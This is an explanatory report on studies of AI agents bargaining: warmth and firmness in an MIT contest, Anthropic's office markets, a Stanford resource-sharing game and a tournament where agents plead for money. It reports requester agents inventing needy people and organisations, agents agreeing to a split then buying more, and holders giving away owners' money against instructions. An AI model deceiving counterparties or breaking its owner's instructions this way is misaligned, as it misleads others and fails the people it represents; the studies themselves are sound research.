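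In this example, the opponents lose more from the coldness than the cold agent does. The competition had the same pattern. In the table negotiation, 50 extra points of warmth in the opponent were worth about $13.50 to an agent, compared with $6 for 50 extra points of its own warmth. The opponent's warmth was also worth more in the other three negotiations.

MIT Sloan gives two examples of how entrants combined these traits. Other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, whose prompt stated that "fairness or perception does not matter—only winning". It struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value". It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving a good impression.

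Being warm without being firm could cost an agent money. A seller called Mr. Nice Guy, which scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, asked $100 for the chair and mentioned some unexpected expenses, a mild guilt appeal. The buyer replied that a local store had a similar chair for $120 and asked for a price closer to that, even though it was higher than the seller's. The seller could have agreed to more than $100. Instead, it conceded $10 by proposing to "meet in the middle at $90", which it called a fair compromise, although the buyer hadn't yet named a lower figure. The buyer asked for $80, which it also called fair, and the seller eventually accepted as a gesture of goodwill. If the store's price was the buyer's real alternative, the buyer gained $40.

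Mr. Nice Guy's prompt also told it to offer whatever would most help the other side. A high warmth score can therefore reflect generous offers as well as kind words. The round-robin format meant that warm and cold agents faced nearly the same opponents, but entrants chose their own prompts, and warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. The results therefore don't show what would happen if someone added friendly sentences to an otherwise identical agent.

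### Hard bargaining in Anthropic's office markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which 69 employees of its San Francisco office bought and sold their own belongings through Claude agents. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each participant had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

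Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead, so the comparison between models is a randomized experiment.

The comparison between bargaining styles is not randomized, because participants chose their own. One wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and marked which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Anthropic then compared them with everyone else, without separating people who asked for kindness from people who expressed no preference.

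| Comparison in Project Deal | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller: price received | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer: price paid | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

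The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for that reduced the difference to about $1, which was no longer significant. The stronger model, by contrast, gave its owner a clear advantage. A difference of about $2.50 is more than a tenth of the average price, which was $20.05.

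Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the data on instructions are too imprecise to settle this. Project Deal didn't detect an effect of aggression. For aggressive buyers, the p-value implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction, so the true effect could be a saving of $3 per item, which is more than buyers saved by having Opus.

One participant, Rowan, came close to asking his agent to beg. He wanted it to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". When another agent offered a worn folding bike for $75, Rowan's agent replied that he was a humble man without much money and proposed to "meet in the middle at $55", although no one had mentioned $35, the price that would make $55 the midpoint. The seller, an Opus agent, suggested splitting the difference between $55 and $75, and they agreed on $65. When Haiku represented the seller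 in another version of the market, the same buyer got the same bike for $38. This is one chosen example, but it suggests that the result of a plea can depend heavily on which model receives it.

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, so people saw no difference in fairness between the two models, although Haiku was getting them measurably worse prices. An average near 4 could also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but the participants' rankings of their overall results showed no clear difference either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could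 easily be due to chance.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had a more controlled design. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their reading. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the company could measure how well each agent had served its owner. The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to the agents' limited information about their owners' preferences, not to poor trading.

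Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This addresses the main weakness of Project Deal, in which each person's bargaining style was paired with their own goods and asking prices. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Agents told to be tough and unsparing had a slight advantage in the book trades, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Financial Times reporting. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that ranked lower on their owners' lists so that every agent could bring one home. This concern for fairness led to a worse result for the owner, as warmth did in the MIT contest once a deal was certain. These agents acted fairly, but they were not necessarily yielding to an appeal.

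### Where accusations and moral criticism fit

Accusations of unfairness and moral criticism are hostile in tone, but they also appeal to a norm. If only their tone matters, the MIT results suggest that they would lead to fewer deals. Warmth in that study included being nonjudgmental, so a prompt that told an agent to condemn its opponents would probably have scored low on warmth. Dominant agents could hold to a price and cite their alternatives with little measurable loss of deals, so an agent that wants a better price may not need to call the other side greedy.

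Appealing to a norm could make a harsh message easier or harder to accept. It gives the listener a reason for the complaint, but it also implies that the listener has behaved badly, which a plain refusal doesn't. Neither the MIT competition nor Anthropic's trials isolate the effect of such appeals. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the competition transcripts for gratitude, questions, apologies, hedging, positive language and a few similar features, but not for claims about fairness or for blame. Anthropic's category of aggressive instructions included requests to make low opening offers, which involve no moral claim. Warmth scores can't be used to measure norm-based appeals either, because friendly agents such as Mr. Nice Guy also make them.

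An accusation is probably also riskier when the listener can easily leave. Agents in the MIT furniture negotiations knew that a store would buy or sell the same item, so walking away from an unpleasant opponent was practical. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating even if it is treated disrespectfully. A small supplier that depends on one large customer might therefore put up with accusations that would have ended the negotiation over the chair.

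## Fairness talk in a shared-resource game

Vaccaro and colleagues didn't count claims about fairness in their transcripts, but Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins of Stanford University did so for a different kind of negotiation. For *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, published in May 2026, they had pairs of models discuss how to share a pool of resources and then buy from it. They also recorded the purchases, so we can compare how often a model talks about fairness with how often it takes an equal amount.

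### The game

In a typical round, the pool holds 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has $18 to spend, and unspent money is worth nothing. It can buy at most two of the three resources. Each agent also has three private projects that turn resources into points. For example, one project turns 3 stone into 9 points, and the agent can repeat it for as long as the stone lasts.

Before buying, each agent can send the other up to five messages. Nothing they say is binding. They then submit their purchases at the same time, and if they ask for more of any resource than the pool holds, both get zero for the round. A game lasts four rounds.

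The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own total reward and doesn't mention fairness. But it includes a sample reply with the private thought "They might want gold. I should bluff," which gave the agents some encouragement to be cagey.

Yao and colleagues varied how far the two agents' interests conflicted. They measured this by dividing the highest total the pair could reach together by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole pool to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents can have their best outcome at once. At 0.8 they have to give up a fifth of that sum between them, and at 0.5, half. They kept only scenarios that every model could solve on its own when it saw both sets of projects, so trouble with the arithmetic does not explain why a pair fell short.

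The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each model played against itself and against the other two. Each of the six pairings played 10 games in each of 12 conditions, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds. About 52% of rounds reached the highest possible joint total. In 15.7% of rounds, the players overdrew the pool and no one received a reward.

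In a smaller set of self-play games with strong conflict, pairs earned 63.2% of the best joint total when they could talk, but only 18.0% when Yao and colleagues removed the messages. Removing messages had little effect on the deal rate in Liang and Xu's price bargaining, where agents could still exchange numeric offers. In the resource game, agents can propose something before buying only by sending messages. The gain therefore shows the value of being able to make a plan at all, and is little evidence about appeals to fairness.

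### Counting fairness talk

Yao and colleagues count a round as containing a fairness appeal if either agent's messages include a term such as "fair", "equal", "split", "half", "even", "mutual", "compromise" or "balance". This keyword method finds fairness appeals in 55.5% of rounds and threats in 19.2%.

The word list is too broad. In one printed game, GPT-5 mini accepts a proposal to take 8 of the 10 stone and 2 of the 10 wood with the words "I accept your split". That counts as a fairness appeal, although it only refers to the division the other agent suggested. The proposal ends with the friendly remark that both sides would "avoid waste", which counts as a threat because "waste" is on the list of threatening words. The word "even" also matches phrases like "even if". The list can also miss accusations of unfairness, because the search matches whole words and "unfair" isn't included.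 The researchers acknowledge that they haven't checked the search results against human labels.

The word counts are still useful for comparing models, because Yao and colleagues break them down by speaker. The table gives the share of rounds in which a model used at least one of the fairness words.

| Model | Strong conflict (0.5) | Mild conflict (0.8) | No conflict (1.0) | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
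| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 47% | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 27% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 53% | 30% | 25% | 36% |

Sonnet used these words most at every level of conflict. Some of the gap could come from a habit of writing "split" or "balance" where another model would write "share". The trait doesn't seem to be common to Anthropic's models. When Sonnet played against itself, 73% of rounds contained a fairness word, compared with 35% in a small exploratory run with the company's cheaper Haiku 4.5. In similar runs, the figure was 45% for GPT-5.4 mini and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

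All three main models used fairness words much more when their interests conflicted strongly. This makes sense if the words are a bargaining tool, since agents that can both have everything they want have little reason to argue about shares. But rounds with strong conflict go worse anyway, with 24.7% ending in an overdrawn pool compared with 6.9% of rounds without conflict, so it is hard to tell from the counts whether fairness talk works.

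The study's main measures also don't show who gained from an appeal, because they track only the joint total. A speaker could raise its own share while the total stayed the same or fell. Sonnet and GPT-5 mini, the two models that used fairness words most, were the most successful pair under strong conflict, with 79.8% of the best joint total. But two copies of Sonnet reached only 63.7%, less than two copies of GPT-5 mini (68.2%), so a high rate of fairness talk doesn't by itself predict success.

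### Equal splits and unclaimed reward

In this study, a round counts as an equal split if both agents buy the same quantity of a shared resource, regardless of what they say. In one game, an agent proposed to "stick with 5 vine each—that's fair", and its partner suggested the same. The first agent then bought 4 and the second bought 5, so the round didn't count as an equal split even though they had agreed on one.

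Yao and colleagues use the term *perfunctory fairness* for an equal split that leaves joint reward unclaimed. Suppose, in an invented example, that two agents share a pool of 10 wood. One needs 6 wood to complete its project, the other needs 4, and each completed project earns a reward of 50. If they take 5 each, the agent that needs 4 earns 50 and has 1 wood left over, while the agent that needs 6 earns nothing. If they divide the wood 6 and 4, each agent earns 50.

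Equal splits occurred in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of these splits fell short of the best joint total. This combination, called perfunctory fairness, therefore occurred in 6.1% of all rounds.

| Model | Equal splits | Perfunctory fairness | Share of equal splits that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9% | 7.3% | 46% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.7% | 6.7% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 4.7% | 44% |

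An equal split takes two agents, so each model's figures partly reflect its partners' behavior. Sonnet used fairness words most often and also split resources equally most often. GPT-5 mini used fairness words somewhat more often than Qwen but split resources equally less often. The differences are small, and three models are too few to show much of a pattern, but the results illustrate that how often a model talks about fairness is a poor guide to how equally it divides resources.

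When one agent opened with an explicit proposal about what the other should take, Sonnet accepted 44% of the time, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. These proposals didn't have to mention fairness, so the figures measure willingness to accept proposals in general.

In 52.3% of the overdrawn rounds, the agents had used words of agreement in their last messages, but many then bought something other than what they had agreed to buy.

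Equal splits fell short about as often as rounds in general did (48.8% compared with about 48%), so perfunctory fairness may be less harmful than it sounds. The comparison is rough because the general figure includes overdrawn rounds. The count of equal splits may include some too, since the definition would cover two agents that each ask for 9 of 10 units and get nothing. Also, 6.1% of 2,880 rounds is about 176, but the paper's breakdown of failures lists only 112 rounds under perfunctory fairness and has a separate group for overdrawn ones.

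The label also doesn't show how much players lose by splitting a resource equally. In the game in which GPT-5 mini wrote "I accept your split", it had first proposed 5 stone each. Its partner needed only 1 stone for its best project and objected that the other 4 would go to waste. The partner suggested taking 2 stone and 8 wood instead, and GPT-5 mini, which privately called this proposal fair, agreed. But the partner then tried to buy all 10 wood. This brought their combined request to 12, so both got zero.

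Based on the list of projects, the original proposal would have earned 18 points, because 5 stone each and enough wood would have let each agent complete one project worth 9. This equal split would have counted as perfunctory fairness only because it fell one point short of the best possible total of 19. The agents lost those 18 points by trying to improve on it.

In other scenarios, equal splits waste more. In one with strong conflict, the first agent earns 9 points for every 3 stone. The second earns 9 points for every 3 stone and 1 wood, or 4 points for every 2 stone. Both also have projects that use gold, but these earn very few points.

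| Stone for first agent | Stone for second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 9 | 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 29 |

The first agent loses nothing when the split moves from 5 and 5 to 3 and 6, because it can't use a fourth or fifth stone. An equal split is therefore wasteful. But the highest total requires one agent to take nearly all the stone and leave the other with 2 points. An agent instructed to maximise its own reward has good reason to refuse 2 points and hold out for half.

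The agents could solve this by taking turns, which would earn each of them 29 points over two rounds, more than two equal splits would. But they rarely did. In games with fixed projects, the higher earner changed from one round to the next in only 16.3% of cases, and kept alternating through all four rounds in 2.2%.

### Laziness, morality or caution

Yao and colleagues think the models split resources equally mostly because an equal split looks acceptable and spares them the work of finding out what each side needs. At least two other explanations are plausible. The models may have a moral preference for equality, perhaps learned from human writing, or they may be making a safe guess because they don't know the other side's projects.

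In the most relevant test, the researchers showed both agents each other's projects before they began to talk. They ran 120 of these games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini and compared them with the pair's ordinary games. Perfunctory fairness fell from 5.0% of rounds (about 24) to 1.7% (about 8), and joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the best total.

This result is evidence against a strong preference for equal quantities, because an agent with that preference could have kept taking the same amount as its partner even if that left both worse off. Sonnet might have done so, since it split equally most often, but it wasn't part of the test. Its equal splits may also be specific to this game. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that Claude's agreements were often lopsided in a test of model-to-model contracts.

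A preference for equal *rewards* is harder to rule out. An agent that wants both sides to earn the same but doesn't know what the other side can earn might well start with equal quantities. Once it sees the projects, it can choose a split that equalizes rewards, as in the example with 10 wood, where taking 6 and 4 gives each agent 50. Perfunctory fairness would then fall because the agent cared about equal rewards and now knew how to achieve them.

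*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a task that could help here. Two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent gets 2 points per unit of the first good and 1 per unit of the second, and the other has the opposite values. Each agent gets 150 points if they halve both goods, but 200 if each takes all of the good it values more. Both splits give the agents equal rewards, so a preference for equal rewards would give an informed agent no reason to halve the goods. The paper predicts, but has not shown, that models will tend to halve them anyway.

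The transparency test is less helpful for choosing between the effort and caution explanations. Showing agents the projects removes their ignorance and also saves them the work of asking, so wasteful equal splits should become rarer under either explanation.

Other evidence on effort is mixed. Sonnet used up its message allowance more often than the other two models, which tended to stop talking and buy early. If equal splits came from cutting conversations short, Sonnet should have made the fewest, but it made the most. However, Sonnet also reasoned the least in private, using roughly 1,400 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per round, compared with about 2,200 for Qwen and 2,500 for GPT-5 mini. The less a model reasoned, the more often it split equally, as the effort account would predict. But different developers' models divide text into tokens differently, and three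 models could easily fall into this order by chance.

The agents disclosed details of their projects in only 15.5% of rounds. *When Plans Collide*, which describes a game of the same design, concludes that agents disclosed too little to form good plans. When Yao and colleagues told Qwen and Sonnet to begin each round by sharing their projects, the proportion of strong-conflict rounds that reached the best total rose from 20.7% to 28.8%, though the test covered only 20 games. So the agents could have exchanged the information but usually didn't, apparently from lack of effort.

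It could also be strategy. An agent that reveals what it needs also reveals what it would make concessions to get, and these agents' prompt mentioned bluffing. But *Mind or Message?* (2026) suggests that strategy doesn't fully explain it.

In one set of negotiations, pairs of models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but 76.6% of their deals missed the best outcome on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing. There was nothing to divide fairly on that issue, so these failures look more like a failure to find out what the other side wanted.

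Caution has the most direct support from the rules of the game. If both agents keep to half of a resource, they can't overdraw it, whatever their projects are. An agent that asks for 6 has to trust its partner to take no more than 4, and both get nothing if the partner takes more. A judge model labelled agents' bids as too timid in 32.1% of the 112 rounds listed under perfunctory fairness, compared with 17.6% of all rounds that fell short. Nobody had checked these labels against human ones either, so the difference is only suggestive.

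Agents sometimes justify an even split by saying they don't know each other's values. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) quotes an exchange from another game, in which two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the numbers they commit. One agent, which valued each token at 80, called a 50/50 split "the cleanest fair outcome" and argued that matching numbers made sense "without knowing each other's values". Its partner, which valued each token at only 1, agreed at once and called matching a focal point, meaning an option that stands out enough for both sides to settle on it. The even split was a poor deal for the agent that proposed it, which would have received almost 99 tokens if both had committed their true values.

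A safe guess seems the best explanation for many of the equal splits, and a moral preference for equal quantities the worst. The agents may well have stayed ignorant to save effort. A cleaner test would keep the projects hidden but remove the penalty for overdrawing, for example by scaling both purchases down to fit the pool. Equal splits should then become rarer if they are a precaution, but stay about as common if they are a shortcut.

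Better information didn't solve the pairs' other problems. When they could see both sets of projects, Qwen and GPT-5 mini reached the best joint total no more often than before. After settling on a plan that stayed within the pool but fell short of the best total, they repeated it unchanged 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that agents in a different bargaining task who knew the other side's preferences described them accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better outcomes.

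## Emotional requests for money among fifteen agents

In the shared-resource game, each agent could lose its whole reward if the other didn't cooperate. An agent has much less reason to respond to an appeal when it already holds the money and gets nothing for giving it away. Fardeen Sadab and colleagues at the Islamic University of Technology in Dhaka created this situation in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, published in October 2026. One agent, the requester, asks for money for a cause. The other, the holder, has $100 and instructions to keep as much of it as possible. There is no surplus to divide, so the outcome is the share of the $100 that the holder gives away.

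### The game and the appeals

The requester's prompt allowed emotional appeal, empathy, urgency and logical reasoning, but ruled out threats, coercion and deception. It also invited the requester to make up the story of whoever needed help, so the ban on deception can't have covered the cause. In *AREG*, Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) ran an earlier version of the game with eight models. The requesters invented names, organisations and scenes of distress without being asked to, since their prompt only told them to be a friendly salesperson or fundraiser.

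According to the holder's prompt, it had won the money in a lottery and could donate or invest some of it if that seemed reasonable, but its priority was to keep the money. Only the holder knew how much was left. Each agent could send up to ten messages. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, read the holder's replies and recorded every explicit promise of a dollar amount. Grok was also one of the players, which isn't ideal, but on 60 randomly chosen replies its figures differed from those of human annotators by only $0.22 on average.

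Thirteen of the fifteen agents were existing models from eight developers. The researchers made the other two by training existing models further on persuasive dialogues. Every agent played both roles against every other agent, for a total of 1,049 games.

Requesters most often declared gratitude and rapport (35.5% of turns) or emotional appeals (17.1%) as their strategy. They less often declared stressing the donation's impact (5.2%), closing the request (4.8%), urgency (3.9%) or personal stories (3.3%), and rarely declared reciprocity (0.7%) or explicit logical argument (0.6%). Emotional appeals and personal stories are the closest to guilt appeals, though a requester can describe someone's need without making the holder feel responsible for it.

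The true share of logical argument is probably higher. The researchers sorted the strategies with a word search that checked for gratitude first and emotion second, and stopped at the first match. Logical argument was seventh of the eight categories, so a plan to thank the holder and give it a reason would have counted as gratitude.

Holders gave away about $21 on average. They gave nothing in 47% of games and everything in 11%.

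### How much each side explains

If a holder gives away $70, the requester may have been persuasive or the holder may have been easy to persuade. A single game can't separate the two explanations, but a tournament in which every agent plays every other agent can. Each holder played about 70 games, four or six against each of the other fourteen agents. Because the holders all faced nearly the same requesters, unusually good requesters can't explain why one holder has an unusually high average loss. The requesters also faced nearly the same holders, so a requester's average takings indicate how persuasive it was.

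The holders' average losses ranged from 0% to 83.5% of the money, while the requesters' average takings ranged only from 9.1% to 31.9%. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, can express this contrast in percentages, and the published averages and effect sizes are enough for a rough calculation.

| Quantity | Standard deviation | Variance | Compared with individual games |
|---|---|---|---|
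| Share given away in individual games | about 33 points | about 1,070 | 100% |
| Averages of the fifteen holders | about 23 points | about 530 | 49% |
| Averages of the fifteen requesters | about 5 points | about 30 | 3% |

An average over 70 games still contains some luck, which makes the agents look more different than they are. Sadab and colleagues used a statistical model to correct for this and concluded that the holder's identity explains 47% of the variance and the requester's identity 2%. Another 3% comes from particular pairings, in which a requester does unusually well or badly against one holder. Almost half of the variance is unexplained, because the same two agents often got different results when they met again.

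A few extreme agents account for much of the gap. Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 never gave away half their money or more, and on average they lost less than 2%. One of the fine-tuned agents gave away more than four fifths. Without these three holders and the two fine-tuned agents, the holder's identity explains 22% of the variance and the requester's 4%. Leaving out only the two fine-tuned agents, which the researchers trained themselves, the figures are 29% and 2%. These are probably the most useful figures for someone choosing among existing models, because they include the three firmest holders, which anyone could have used.

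All of these figures may partly measure obedience. The prompt told every holder to keep the money, and the models may differ more in how strictly they follow that instruction than in how strongly a plea affects them. A neutral prompt, such as one telling holders to give whatever seems reasonable, could shrink the differences between them, but the researchers didn't test one.

### One person in need or many

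Wording could still have mattered even though the requester's identity explained only 2% of the variance. If all fifteen requesters had sent the same plea, identity would have explained nothing, even if that plea had decided every game. The requesters did have nearly identical prompts, and more than half of their turns were classified as rapport or emotional appeal. If a requester used a better plea in one game than in another, the effect of that change would also add to the unexplained variance rather than to the 2%.

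The researchers therefore measured seven features of the messages, including length, urgency and expressions of thanks. Once the statistical model included both agents' identities, these features explained only another 3.6% of the variance. Even that probably overstates the effect of wording. Requesters who asked for specific sums and said thank you got more money, but requesters also have more reason to say thank you, and more time to ask again, when the holder is already giving.

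A better test is to vary the appeal deliberately. In half of the games, the requester was prompted to raise money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group of people in a humanitarian crisis. The contrast comes from research on charity, in which people sometimes gave more to a single identified victim, though a large replication published in 2024 didn't find this. The different prompts changed what requesters wrote. They named a person in 79.9% of their turns when raising money for an individual, compared with 43.5% when raising it for a group.

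Holders gave 19.8% of their money to individuals and 22.0% to groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). That result alone is weak evidence that the framing made no difference, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen margin in either direction. The data ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, or about $6.50 per game (p = 0.016), but not effects larger than 0.15 standard deviations, or about $4.90 (p = 0.09).

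A sum of $6.50 is nearly a third of the average transfer, so it may be too large to ignore. The evidence is stronger against the idea that one named person raises more money than a group, since any such advantage is unlikely to exceed about $1.10. A technical fault explains part of the observed difference. In all 35 games in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, was to plead for an individual, its connection failed on the first turn, and the researchers scored these games as zero. Without them, the difference shrinks from 0.07 to 0.02 standard deviations.

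Requesters in both versions pleaded for people in need, so the test shows only that the choice of beneficiary made little difference. To measure the effect of pleading itself, some requesters would have to ask for the money without any emotional appeal, and none had instructions to do so. The feigned desperation in NegotiationArena was closer to such a test, but the begging agents there also changed their offers.

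### Pleading well and resisting well

The table covers the larger models and one of the fine-tuned agents. The last column comes from searching the holder's private reasoning for terms such as "manipulation", "guilt" and "emotional appeal".

| Agent | Average taken as requester | Average given away as holder | Turns as holder in which it noted a persuasion attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16.6% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
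| Grok 4 | 26.5% | 0.3% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.1% | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.2% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19.8% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 12.0% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.9% | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.6% | 30.2% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to persuade | 19.8% | 83.5% | 3.3% |

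Skill at asking for money is a poor predictor of skill at keeping it. Grok 4.1 Fast was the best at keeping money but one of the weaker agents at asking for it. DeepSeek-R1 took the most money but lost more than most of the large models. Across all fifteen agents, the correlation between the average amount taken and the average amount kept was 0.17. Sakhawat and Sadab also found a weak relationship in their earlier tournament (0.33, not statistically significant). Both samples are too small to rule out a moderate link, but even a moderate link would be too weak for a user to judge an agent's resistance by its persuasiveness.

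Claude Opus 4.6 gave away more than any other large model, although it noted persuasion attempts almost as often as the two Grok models. It kept more than half of its money, which counted as a win, in 85.7% of games. Even if it gave away everything in the other games, it must have given at least $18 on average in its wins. This looks more like a habit of donating than a failure to notice the tactic. The prompt allowed reasonable donations, so an owner might not object to a gift of $18, but it also told the holder to prioritize keeping the money.

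Losses also depend heavily on the prompt and the opponents. Four of the models had played in the earlier tournament, where the holder's prompt described it as a "savvy consumer". Grok 4.1 Fast lost 13.1% there, Llama 4 Maverick 14.2%, DeepSeek-V3.2 18.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21.5%. All four lost far less in the later tournament, though Grok again lost the least of them and Gemini the most. Of all the holders in the earlier tournament, GPT-5.2 lost the least, at 4.1%.

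### The first reply

In 398 of the 557 games in which money changed hands, the holder made its first promise in its first reply. When the first reply promised nothing, the requester got nothing in about three quarters of games, despite having up to nine more messages. This doesn't fit the idea that persistent pleading wears a holder down.

The fifteen holders refused the opening request in 27% to 100% of games, and those that refused more often lost less overall (a rank correlation of −0.73). Some of this relationship is automatic, because a gift in the first reply counts toward the total loss. The correlation was almost the same (−0.75) when the researchers estimated the refusal rate from one half of each holder's games and the losses from the other half. This check rules out luck within the same games as the explanation, but it doesn't remove the automatic part.

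The size of the first gift also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of opening requests, but its first gifts were small, and it lost 10.8% in total. Among all holders, 4% of those whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything, compared with 80% of those whose first gift was between $25 and $50. Sakhawat and Sadab suggest that requesters succeed by getting a small initial donation and building on it, but in the later tournament small first gifts rarely led holders to give everything.

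The earlier tournament also seems to contradict the finding about refusal because the two studies measure refusal differently. In the earlier one, holders that used phrases such as "no" or "I will not" lost slightly more, while those that asked for proof or credentials lost less. In the later one, any first reply that promises no money counts as a refusal, so a request for proof would qualify. Withholding the money at the start predicts a small loss, whether or not the holder says no.

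A short test may be enough to check an agent before letting it hold money. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* estimates that twenty opening requests per agent would rank agents by their later losses about as well as the full tournament does. The researchers drew these requests from games with many different requesters, so a test with one fixed request might do worse.

### Training a holder to give or refuse

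Training greatly changed resistance to pleas, in both directions. The researchers weakened it by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the model always played the persuader. The dialogues contained almost no examples of declining a request. With the same opponents and prompts, the original model gave away 12.4% of its money as a holder, and the fine-tuned one gave away 83.5%. The average gift in the first reply rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

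The training did little to improve the model's ability to get money as a requester, the skill it was meant to teach. The fine-tuned model took 19.8% of the money in that role, compared with 9.1% for the original. But half of the original's games as a requester failed for technical reasons, and it must have taken about 18% in the other half. A company that fine-tunes a sales assistant this way could therefore end up with an agent that sells no better and gives money away far more readily.

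The researchers attribute the collapse to the lack of refusals in the dialogues. That is plausible, but they had also added a short empathetic opening to most of the persuader's messages and removed hedging, so the model may have learned to answer every message with warm agreement. A second set of dialogues, edited in the same way but with refusals included, would distinguish between these explanations.

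To strengthen resistance to the requests, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4, using only 842 replies from games in which the Grok models had given nothing. They trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to imitate two successful DeepSeek requesters, then had the trained and untrained versions play each other.

| Requester | Untrained holder gives away | Trained holder gives away |
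|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained | 99.0% | 2.1% |

Training the holder changed the result far more than training the requester. But the untrained holder already gave away so much that a better requester could gain less than ten more percentage points. Against two other small models, training raised the requester's takings from 43.6% to 68.0%, so it can help when the holder neither gives away almost everything nor always refuses.

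Refusing everything is the best way to keep the money in this game, and the trained holder kept the full $100 in 98% of its games. A buyer or seller that refused everything would miss profitable deals. The training examples contained no offers worth accepting, and the researchers didn't test whether the trained holder could recognise one.

### Helping a model in distress

A holder may give way to a plea because it is inclined to help other models. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo looked for that inclination in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program published in November. They call it *welfare regard*, a disposition to consider another's possible benefit or harm for its own sake, and their tests measure behaviour that looks like it. The tests aren't bargaining experiments, because the agents don't negotiate over a price and the study doesn't test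 whether showing distress gets better terms.

In one setting, the tested model managed another agent, and an automated reviewer insulted that agent's work. The subordinate's prompt told it to report how such treatment affected it. In another, the model was working on its own task when a peer on a shared forum wrote that it was failing at a difficult proof. In two further settings, which involved resources rather than distress, the tested model controlled computing capacity or a budget, and the other agent had none and could give nothing back.

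| Model | Comforted insulted subordinate | Comforted or praised struggling peer | Offered that peer help | Gave up computing capacity | Gave up budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 15% | 3% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 5% | 3% | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 22% | 29% | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 30% | 12% | 98% | 4% |

Claude was the most likely to comfort a subordinate, Kimi to support a peer and Gemini to offer practical help. Grok got stuck posting idle status updates and hardly engaged with the forum, so its zeros are not evidence of coldness. When models monitored a conversation between an abusive agent and its helper, Grok was the most likely to intervene, doing so in 97% of cases.

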